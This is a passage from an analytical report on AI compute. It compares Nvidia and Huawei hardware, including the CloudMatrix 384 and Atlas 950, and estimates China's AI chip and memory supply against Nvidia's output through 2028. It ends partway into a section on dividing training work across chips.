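Buyers care about the whole chip, and whole chips are improving faster than transistors. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, with a range of 36% to 66%. Performance means peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. At the average rate, a developer who kept buying the same chip at the same price would get about a seventh as much performance per dollar as its competitors after five years.

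Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 and about 3.6 times as much as the A100. Nvidia's weakened H20 offers about a third as much as the H100. Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times as much as the H100, partly because Epoch AI uses Google's own cost for it, without the margin an outside buyer would pay. These figures use peak speeds and purchase prices, so including electricity and networking costs would change the comparison.

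Over a longer period, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while their prices doubled about every five years and their power consumption every 15. Performance therefore grew faster per watt than per dollar. Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed, so additional arithmetic circuits are increasingly likely to sit idle for lack of data, as *Defying Moore* predicts.

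Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the difference between using an old chip and making a new chip on an old process. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the P100, CSET's reference chip, and 37 times the performance per dollar. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 16 to 5 nanometres allows 5.3 times as many transistors in the same area and makes them 2.5 times as fast, a combined gain of 13. The remaining factor of about 15 came from design. For example, Nvidia added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and joined two large pieces of silicon to make one chip. A new chip made on the P100's process could include such design improvements, so unlike the P100 it would lack only the gain from transistors.

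The studies also measure different things. Khan and Mann estimate the cost of production and electricity, and their tenfold figure applies to processes older than 16 nanometres. *Defying Moore* estimates speed between 12 and 3 nanometres, assuming equal memory and leaving out electricity costs. Both can be roughly right, but the second comparison is closer to China's position, because Chinese companies design new AI chips and their most advanced process is probably in the 7-nanometre class. Barnett and Scher asked whether less advanced factories would reduce performance by a factor of 1.3 or of five. For 7 nanometres compared with 3, the article's formula gives a factor of about 1.45 with equal memory and about 2.9 with memory five years behind.

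## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and its successors

CloudMatrix 384 is a Chinese AI system in which 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips work as one machine. Huawei calls such a machine a SuperPoD, and the general term is supernode. Huawei began delivering the hardware in March 2025 as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, and its cloud business rents out the same hardware as CloudMatrix 384. The system is the main current test of whether a country can make up for worse chips by using more chips, more links between them and more electricity.

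Nvidia's closest equivalent is the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C is only about a third as fast as a Blackwell chip, but Huawei uses more than five times as many, which brings CloudMatrix to 300 petaflop/s in BF16. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia system and uses 2.5 times as much energy per operation. CloudMatrix must therefore be about 1.6 times as fast (4.1/2.5), which puts the NVL72 at roughly 180 petaflop/s.

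CloudMatrix does better on memory, with 3.6 times the capacity and 2.1 times the bandwidth of the NVL72. It needs 1.9 times as much power per unit of bandwidth, but only 1.2 times as much per unit of capacity.

The system is stronger evidence of Huawei's skill in networking than of China's ability to manufacture chips. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made the silicon in most 910Cs on a 7-nanometre process, and that the high-bandwidth memory came from South Korea.

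### Why the links are optical

Copper cables are fast and reliable, but electrical signals weaken with distance. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) puts the practical limit for Nvidia's electrical links at about one metre. That is enough for an NVL72, which fits in one rack. Huawei's slower chips take up 12 racks, with four more for switches, so most links have to run between racks, a distance that optical fibre can cover.

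*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the network, which Huawei calls UnifiedBus. Each of the 48 servers holds eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links, each to a different central switch, and every central switch has 48 ports, one for each server. A message between any two servers therefore passes through only one of the 112 central switches. The links leaving a server have as much total capacity as the links inside it, so traffic does not back up when leaving the server. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data moves between servers instead of within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

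This network needs a very large number of optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. CloudMatrix has 6,912 of them, or 18 for every chip. In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues explain that the transceivers and the two layers of switches made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

Huawei's later Atlas 960E gives some idea of how much power optical modules use. The system, unveiled in September 2026, has 4,096 chips and puts the optical parts close to them instead of in separate plug-in modules. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of the new parts do the work of 48,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, nearly a fifth of what an H100 draws, so the ordinary modules must use at least that much.

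The large number of transceivers also makes failures more frequent. If one transceiver in a hundred failed each year, a CloudMatrix system would lose 69 a year, more than one a week. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, his speech at Huawei's 2025 conference, Eric Xu (2025) acknowledged that existing optical cables were not reliable enough for large supernodes. He said Huawei had made optical links 100 times as reliable and extended their range to more than 200 metres. The newer network detects a fault on a light path within about 100 nanoseconds and moves the traffic to another path without interrupting programs. Huawei has an interest in presenting these improvements favourably.

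Large training runs stop for many other reasons too. 陶 recalls that when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or almost eight times a day. Huawei designed the recovery system in its cloud service for the newer Ascend 950 to keep training going for 40 days and to restart it within ten minutes of a failure, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). With eight failures a day and ten-minute restarts, a cluster would lose about 5% of its time. The 40 days and ten minutes are design targets, though, and Huawei's customers may see different results.

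### Running DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix

Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, measured how fast 256 of CloudMatrix's 384 chips run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters.

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 separate sub-networks, or experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them. This saves a lot of arithmetic, since each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. But the experts sit on different chips. In each of these layers, the chips must send each token's data to several others and then collect the results, so a slow network would leave the processors idle.

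The researchers could spread the experts very widely because CloudMatrix's network is fast. They used 160 chips to write answers. Each 910C consists of two pieces of silicon, so they had 320 places for experts. They filled these with the 256 experts, 32 copies of a shared expert that every token uses, and 32 spare copies of experts to even out the load.

The table compares the results with published figures for Nvidia chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made for China. SGLang is free software for running language models.

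| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | H100 with SGLang | H800 in DeepSeek's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 5,655 | 6,288 | 4,026 |
| Writing answers | 1,943 | 2,172 | 1,850 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed on both tasks. The paper's efficiency figures imply that the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is about 76% of the H100's, so Huawei's system used a somewhat larger share of its chips' peak speed. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, so the researchers converted the model to 8-bit whole numbers, which hardly changed its accuracy. For example, on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the converted model scored 90.8% and DeepSeek's own version 91.1%.

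These are good results for the older chip, but the comparison has weaknesses. Zuo and colleagues did not run the Nvidia tests themselves, and the published tests differ in their settings. Each H100 handled 128 requests at once and took about 56 milliseconds per token, while each 910C handled 96 at 49 milliseconds. The paper's abstract also gives a higher figure for reading prompts, 6,688 tokens per second, which assumes the work divides perfectly among the model's experts. Under the same assumption, the H100 reaches 7,417 tokens per second.

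The paper gives more weight to speed divided by peak performance, and CloudMatrix beats every Nvidia system in the comparison on that measure. The measure makes a chip with slow arithmetic look better than it is whenever memory limits speed, as it often does when a model writes text. The Nvidia chips in the comparison are also of the H100's generation. CloudMatrix would compare less favorably with an NVL72, which has faster chips and its own tightly connected network.

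The system produces less text overall when it has to respond to each user quickly. When the researchers required each token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, each chip's total output fell from 1,943 tokens per second to 538, because it could work on only eight requests at a time.

### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei has also trained large models on its own chips. Its Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that training used about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation, and that the model performs about as well as DeepSeek-R1. The developers simulated several designs before choosing one, then reworked the software to reduce memory use and traffic between chips.

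At the 50% utilization that Scher and colleagues assumed, 3,600 of the same chips would have matched Huawei's 6,000. Part of the shortfall comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which creates extra traffic between chips on any hardware.

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers limited that traffic for a smaller model. They divided the experts among only two groups of chips, whereas Zuo and colleagues spread them over 320 silicon dies to run DeepSeek-R1. Together with software improvements from the larger project, the new settings raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms without any change to the hardware. A gain of that size would take a system from 20% to 27%, for example.

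Huawei's Pangu results show that developers can train a large model on Ascend chips, but Huawei's engineers know the chips better than any customer does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

### Matching a one-gigawatt Nvidia site

Suppose that a Chinese developer wants to match the peak speed of an American site with one gigawatt of NVL72 systems. Parshall's figure of 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent implies that each NVL72 draws about 120 kilowatts. The table shows the result, counting only the power used by the computing equipment. It assumes that the equipment runs at full load all year and that electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour.

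| | NVL72 site | CloudMatrix site |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 8,300 | 5,000 |
| Chips | 600,000 | 1.92 million |
| Peak speed in BF16 | 1,500 exaflop/s | 1,500 exaflop/s |
| Power | 1.0 gigawatt | 2.5 gigawatts |
| Electricity per year | 8.8 terawatt-hours | 21.9 terawatt-hours |
| Electricity cost per year | $0.53 billion | $1.31 billion |

The Chinese developer pays about $0.8 billion more a year for electricity. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would be $1.3 billion.

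The extra electricity would cost much less than the chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT, for which no authoritative price exists. At that price, 1.92 million chips would cost $38 billion, and the same number of older 910Cs would cost $19 billion if each costs half as much. Four years of extra electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would add $3.2 billion, or between 8% and 16% of the cost of the chips. A local government that paid half of the extra bill would save the developer $0.4 billion a year, which would help but would not determine whether the developer built the site.

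If the Nvidia chips ran at 40% utilisation and the Ascends at 30%, the developer would need a third more hardware and power, or about 2.6 million Ascends and 3.3 gigawatts in total. Maintenance would also take a lot of labour. The 5,000 systems contain almost 35 million transceivers, and if 1% failed each year, technicians would have to replace about 950 a day.

One advantage of Huawei's design at this size is that there are fewer supernodes to coordinate, with 5,000 at the Chinese site compared with 8,300 at the American one. Training across a whole site involves traffic between supernodes, which travels over a slower network than traffic within them.

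Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips but not of power. They point out that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Another 1.5 gigawatts is small by comparison. Chips are a more serious obstacle, since Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds in 2026, fewer than this one site would need.

### Eric Xu's plan

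In his September 2025 speech, Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated his statement to the same conference a year earlier that mainland China "will lag behind in semiconductor manufacturing process nodes for a relatively long time". He said AI would still need enormous computing power, which Huawei had to supply using the processes "practically available" in China. Its answer was to build supernodes and join them into still larger clusters. He said the company had started work on UnifiedBus in 2019 because it lacked access to advanced processes and had therefore concentrated on "making breakthroughs by combining chips".

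Xu then announced two successors to the Atlas 900. The training speeds below are Huawei's projections. I calculated the first row from Xu's statement that the Atlas 950 would train 17 times as fast as the Atlas 900.

| System | Planned date | Chips | Peak speed in FP8 | Training speed (tokens per second) | Training speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 | On sale | 384 | No FP8 circuits | 0.29 million | 750 |
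| Atlas 950 | Late 2026 | 8,192 | 8 exaflop/s | 4.91 million | 600 |
| Atlas 960 | Late 2027 | 15,488 | 30 exaflop/s | 15.9 million | 1,030 |

By Huawei's own projections (last column), each chip in the Atlas 950 trains models about 20% more slowly than the chip it replaces, so the system's whole gain in training speed comes from using 21 times as many chips. A likely reason, according to Epoch AI, is that Huawei made the pieces of processor silicon smaller. The 910C had two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, and reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect, so a larger share of them work. The new chip does have faster links, at two terabytes per second, and circuits for FP8 and even shorter number formats.

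The links had to improve because an Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets and covers 1,000 square metres. Xu said existing technology had a delay of about three microseconds between chips in different cabinets and provided only a fifth of the necessary bandwidth. UnifiedBus 2.0 cuts the delay to 2.1 microseconds. Huawei has published the specifications so that other companies can make compatible parts.

Xu compared the Atlas 950 with the NVL144, a system that Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026. He boasted that Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power, which is an advantage for a buyer who wants the largest possible single machine. But those figures imply that it takes about 8.5 Ascends to match one Nvidia chip, up from 3.2 for CloudMatrix and the NVL72. The number formats differ, but the trend is clear enough that Huawei must connect more and more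 chips to match Nvidia's systems.

Epoch AI puts the gap in peak speed higher, at about 17.5 times by 2027. That is about twice the 8.5 figure, probably because the 144 in the Nvidia system's name refers to individual pieces of silicon, and each package contains two.

Xu also promised a cluster of 64 Atlas 950s for late 2026, with more than 520,000 chips and 524 exaflop/s in FP8. He said it would have 2.5 times as many chips as xAI's Colossus, then the largest AI cluster in the world, and 1.3 times the computing power. A cluster with over a million Ascend 960s would follow a year later.

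### What Huawei had delivered by December 2026

Huawei had installed more than 300 CloudMatrix 384 systems by September 2025, over 750 by summer 2026 and more than 1,000 by September 2026. If each has all 384 chips, they contain at least 384,000 Ascends. Digital Today reports that the city of Shenzhen also runs a cluster of 10,000 910Cs with a speed of about 11,000 petaflop/s. That is 40% more per chip than CloudMatrix achieves in BF16, so the figure probably refers to another number format.

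The Atlas 950 arrived on time, but with an eighth of the chips that Xu described. Huawei first showed a working system in public in July 2026, with 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets of 64. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives the same number of chips for the system that customers can rent, with a speed of one exaflop/s in FP8 and two in a 4-bit format. Huawei opened the service in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. On Epoch AI's figures, the system has about twice the 4-bit speed of 72 Nvidia B300s, the last Blackwell generation, but uses 14 times as many chips.

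Two sites are known to use the new chip. One, in Shanghai, opened in September with room for 1,024 chips. The other, in the southern port of Shantou, opened in November beside a landing station for undersea cables and runs AI models for customers abroad. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts the Shantou site's cost at one billion yuan, or $150 million. At $20,000 per chip, that entire sum would buy only 7,500 chips, slightly fewer than one full Atlas 950 needs.

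Huawei probably cannot build the half-million-chip cluster in 2026. It would take more than 520,000 Ascend 950DTs, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 this year.

Huawei has changed its plans for the next generation as well. It moved the first Ascend 960 up from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Atlas 960E will have 4,096 of these chips, about a quarter of the number Xu planned for the Atlas 960, and will deliver eight exaflop/s in FP8. That matches the speed of a full Atlas 950 with half as many chips, so Huawei is again counting on a faster chip after a generation that relied entirely on adding more chips. Huawei says the new optical parts will double the time between faults and keep the system available 99.8% of the time, or all but about 18 hours a year.

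The largest known order comes from DeepSeek. According to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), the company plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI rates each chip at about half an H100, so the order equals roughly 80,000 H100s. Delivery could take more than a year because Huawei is short of memory and other parts. Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training, but DeepSeek intends to use the chips only to run trained models, the task on which Huawei has published its best results.

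## How many older chips China can get

Scaling out takes many chips, and Huawei makes relatively few. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made about 1.1 million Ascend 910Cs between 2024 and the end of 2026, fewer than the 1.92 million needed to match one gigawatt of Nvidia's NVL72 systems. China also has newer Ascends, chips from smaller Chinese companies, and the Nvidia chips already in the country.

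### The Council on Foreign Relations forecast

The best-known forecast of Huawei's output comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy institute, published it after the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. McGuire opposed that decision and wanted to show that Huawei could not make up for weak chips with large numbers of them.

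In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. Even if it made twice as many each year, as in an aggressive scenario, its chips would provide only about 5%, 4% and 2% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in those years.

McGuire calculated these shares by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. TPP is peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. By this measure, a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100 and an Ascend 950 about 0.5. The table applies these ratings to the aggressive scenario. Its last two rows are approximate because they are derived from McGuire's rounded percentages.

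| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 0.8 million 910Cs | 1 million 910Cs, 1 million 950s | 4 million 950s |
| Huawei's total (H100-equivalents) | 0.64 million | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's total as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Nvidia's total (H100-equivalents) | 13 million | 33 million | 100 million |
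| H100-equivalents per Nvidia chip | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.9 |

Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but each is less powerful, so its total computing power only triples. Nvidia makes 2.25 times as many, each about 3.5 times as powerful, so its total grows eightfold.

The forecast therefore depends more on Nvidia's chips improving than on Nvidia making more of them. If Nvidia still made only 4.5 million chips in 2027, Huawei's share would be about 4.5% instead of 2%. If Nvidia made 10.1 million but they were no better than in 2025, the share would be 7%. If neither the number nor the performance of Nvidia's chips grew, it would be 16%. Huawei could also do better than McGuire assumed, and if its four million chips were twice as powerful as the 950, its share would double to 4%. McGuire adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half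 of Nvidia's. This is consistent with the table, since 80 million 950s would equal 40 million H100s, or 40%.

Comparing chips by peak speed probably overstates Huawei's computing power. McGuire cites DeepSeek's finding that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, rather than the 80% its specifications suggest, which would cut the 2025 share to just under 4%. Counting other companies would also widen the gap. McGuire expected Google's chips to add about a third to Nvidia's 2025 total. He expected Cambricon, Huawei's main Chinese competitor, to add 12% to Huawei's total if it sold 300,000 chips, but it sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025. Epoch AI rates each of those at 0.26 H100s, so they added about 5% to Huawei's total.

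### What Huawei produced in 2025 and 2026

McGuire's aggressive scenario put Huawei's 2025 production at double the highest public estimate the forecast cited, and Epoch AI's central estimate now matches that figure. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's two scenarios. Those chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would provide as much as 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. This is close to McGuire's forecast of 4%, although both companies are producing less than the aggressive scenario assumed.

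Nobody outside Huawei knows how many AI chips it makes. For 2025, the US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips, Bloomberg about 300,000 910Cs, the investment firm Bernstein 700,000 chips across both main models, and SemiAnalysis 805,000. Epoch AI relies mostly on SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed, and suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely in China. If so, the Commerce Department and SemiAnalysis could both be right, since many 910Cs contain processor silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

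Huawei's expected revenue provides a rough check on the 2026 estimate. If the company ships 1.5 million chips, the forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* works out to about $8,000 per chip. That is close to the price of Cambricon's main chip, which sold for about $8,500 in 2025, though Huawei's best chips probably cost much more than its average.

Several developments in 2026 seem to contradict McGuire's pessimism. Huawei had shipped at least 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers by September, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Huawei did not say how many chips they contained, but 1,000 supernodes with 384 of its 910C chips each would come to about 307,000 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

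McGuire assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 950s in 2027, but Huawei has also brought forward the 960. If half of the four million chips in the aggressive scenario were 960s, each with twice the performance of a 950, Huawei's share would be 3% instead of 2%. But an earlier launch does not give Huawei more factory capacity or memory. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted its supply could not keep up with demand.

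Other Chinese companies are expanding too. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes a system from the computer maker Sugon for 100,000 AI processors and new supernodes from Lenovo. These companies compete with Huawei for parts, so their output does not simply add to Huawei's. SMIC makes chips for both Cambricon and Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from China's largest memory maker to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as rivals buy more. A senior vice-president of Moore Threads, another Chinese chip company, told China Daily that computing power was "in short supply".

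Huawei has shelved the global rollout of its AI chips because demand in China exceeds supply, according to Shilov (2026). Foreign customers can still rent Ascend 950s through Huawei's cloud service. But Huawei probably has few chips to spare, since it would otherwise have little reason to hold them back from foreign buyers.

### Manufacturing equipment

China cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so SMIC has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more, and doubts that Chinese companies will have their own advanced lithography machines before 2030.

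McGuire and IFP, a Washington research institute, both attribute China's inability to make AI chips at scale to the controls on manufacturing equipment. These controls make each Huawei chip weaker and reduce the number a factory can produce.

### Yield

Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects land at random on a silicon wafer, a standard approximation is

yield = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the area of the piece. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these worked, only 12% of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres would work on the same process.

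The formula can be used to estimate how much Huawei gained by using smaller pieces of silicon in the Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, 18% of the 665-square-millimetre pieces made for the 910C would work, compared with 35% of the 400-square-millimetre pieces made for the 950, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The 70% is an assumption, and SMIC's actual yields could be higher or lower.

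### High-bandwidth memory

According to Epoch AI, HBM is the part that now limits Huawei's production. SemiAnalysis agreed in an estimate that McGuire cites. It estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million pieces of processor silicon in 2025, enough for 750,000 910Cs, but that a shortage of HBM would limit it to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. That is far below SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 for the year, perhaps because that figure includes more chips made with stockpiled foreign parts.

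Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. The table shows its estimate of where Huawei gets memory for this year's chips. The last column uses the same ratings as before.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
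| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only 120,000 H100-equivalents, about 0.5% of Nvidia's output, depend on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are highly speculative, but the foreign stockpile clearly made Huawei's recent growth look more sustainable than it was.

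Huawei is getting around the shortage with the 950PR, which probably uses a version of the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. This gives it half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. Huawei designed the chip for processing prompts, and it is poorly suited to generating answers, which depends more on memory bandwidth. The 950PR makes up half of the chips Huawei is making this year.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to fill the gap. SemiAnalysis expects it to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Getting usable memory from those wafers is harder, because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. For example, if each of 12 layers had a 95% chance of working, only 54% of stacks would work.

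Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT plans to start making HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, before the end of 2026, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips work. The figure for SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, is about 70%, so it would get roughly two to four times as much working memory from the same number of wafers. A company would not normally start production at such low yields. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, attributes the decision to China's memory shortage and mentions that CXMT also faces restrictions on importing equipment. The disagreement over whether equipment or memory holds China back therefore depends partly on which factory one considers.

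If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each capacity target only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend. Together, these timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They matter less for the 2028 comparison with Nvidia because the gap is so large.

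Huawei's memory shortage should ease by 2028. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia goes from getting 2.7 times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte to getting nine times as much. Huawei's weak processors will then limit it almost as much as its memory supply. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

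Huawei's share is somewhat higher when measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic. If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, its share would be 1.4% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

### Nvidia chips already in China

China bought A100s freely until October 2022. Nvidia then sold it modified versions of the A100 and H100 for about a year, and later the much weaker H20. Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, but each has 15% of an H100's total processing performance, so together they amount to 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power, which puts the country's total at roughly two million H100-equivalents.

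Old chips soon become a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales always grew at that rate and no chips wore out, chips more than two years old would make up 1/2.5², or 16%, of all the computing power ever sold. Chips more than four years old would make up less than 3%. Nvidia's output in 2026 exceeds the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025.

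New products also displace old ones quickly. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue after about half a year on sale, while the H100 brought in less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A country that relied on second-hand chips would draw on a stock that was small compared with each new year's production.

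Those chips also wear out. Epoch AI puts a typical lifespan at three to six years, so most of the A100s that China bought before October 2022 should be gone by the end of 2028. But the range is wide and experts dispute it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in service.

Chinese companies also have less reason than American ones to retire old chips. A company that can get Ascend 950s but not B200s gains fairly little by replacing its A100s, since a 950 does about 1.6 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an A100. If 950s are scarce, it makes sense to install them in a new building and leave the A100s running.

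Old chips therefore matter more in China than elsewhere. If China added only Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and retired nothing, about 70% of its computing power would come from chips it had before that year, compared with less than half worldwide. Permitted sales of H200s would lower China's percentage.

### A country's total and a single cluster

A country with a small share of the world's chips can still build a large cluster if it puts enough of them in one place. Huawei has mostly spread its chips out instead. Its 1,000 supernodes went to more than 370 customers, an average of fewer than three each. If every supernode had 384 chips, that is about 1,000 chips per customer.

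Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026 and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The world's largest AI site reached that size two years earlier, and the record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Horinger now has 7% of the capacity of the current leader, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The leading site passed that level around the end of 2024, so Horinger's lag would grow from two years to about three.

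Horinger holds only a small part of Huawei's chips. Huawei's 2026 output, excluding the 950PRs, comes to about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Putting them all in one place would make a cluster six times the size of Horinger. The largest cluster in the world in June 2025 had 300,000. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing, the site would need a little over one gigawatt, which China could supply. China's government could therefore have the hardware for one very large training run if it wanted one, despite Huawei's 4% share.

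This concentration would leave fewer chips for other users. DeepSeek's order for 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would take half of this year's estimated production of that chip, and a cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents would leave everyone else with only 950PRs and the chips they already owned. Chinese companies also need chips to run their models for customers, so building such a cluster would require a developer to give up revenue or a ministry to overrule several large companies.

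Assembling the chips does not guarantee that a training run will succeed. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as an open question. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

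## Training AI models over slower links

China may have enough AI chips for one very large training run, but they are spread across hundreds of buildings. A developer could use them together only if the sites exchanged data fast enough for the training method. Since 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere have cut the necessary traffic between sites several hundredfold. This is useful to American companies too because, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, five gigawatts of electricity are hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states.

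### Three ways to divide the work

Developers divide a training run among chips in three main ways, often using all three at once, and the amount of traffic between chips varies greatly from one to another. For example, a model might have about 100 billion parameters and 80 layers that each pass on 10,000 numbers per token, and process eight million tokens in each training step.

With tensor parallelism, chips split the arithmetic inside every layer. They must combine their partial results about four times per layer, twice going forward through the model and twice going back. The 10,000 numbers for each token take up 20 kilobytes in 16-bit format, so if one group of chips handled all eight million tokens, each chip would send roughly 100 terabytes per step. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside machines with very fast links, such as Huawei's optical ones.

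Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each station sends only the output of its last layer to the next, so 160 gigabytes pass forward between neighboring stations and 160 pass back. However, chips at the end of the line sit idle until the first results reach them.

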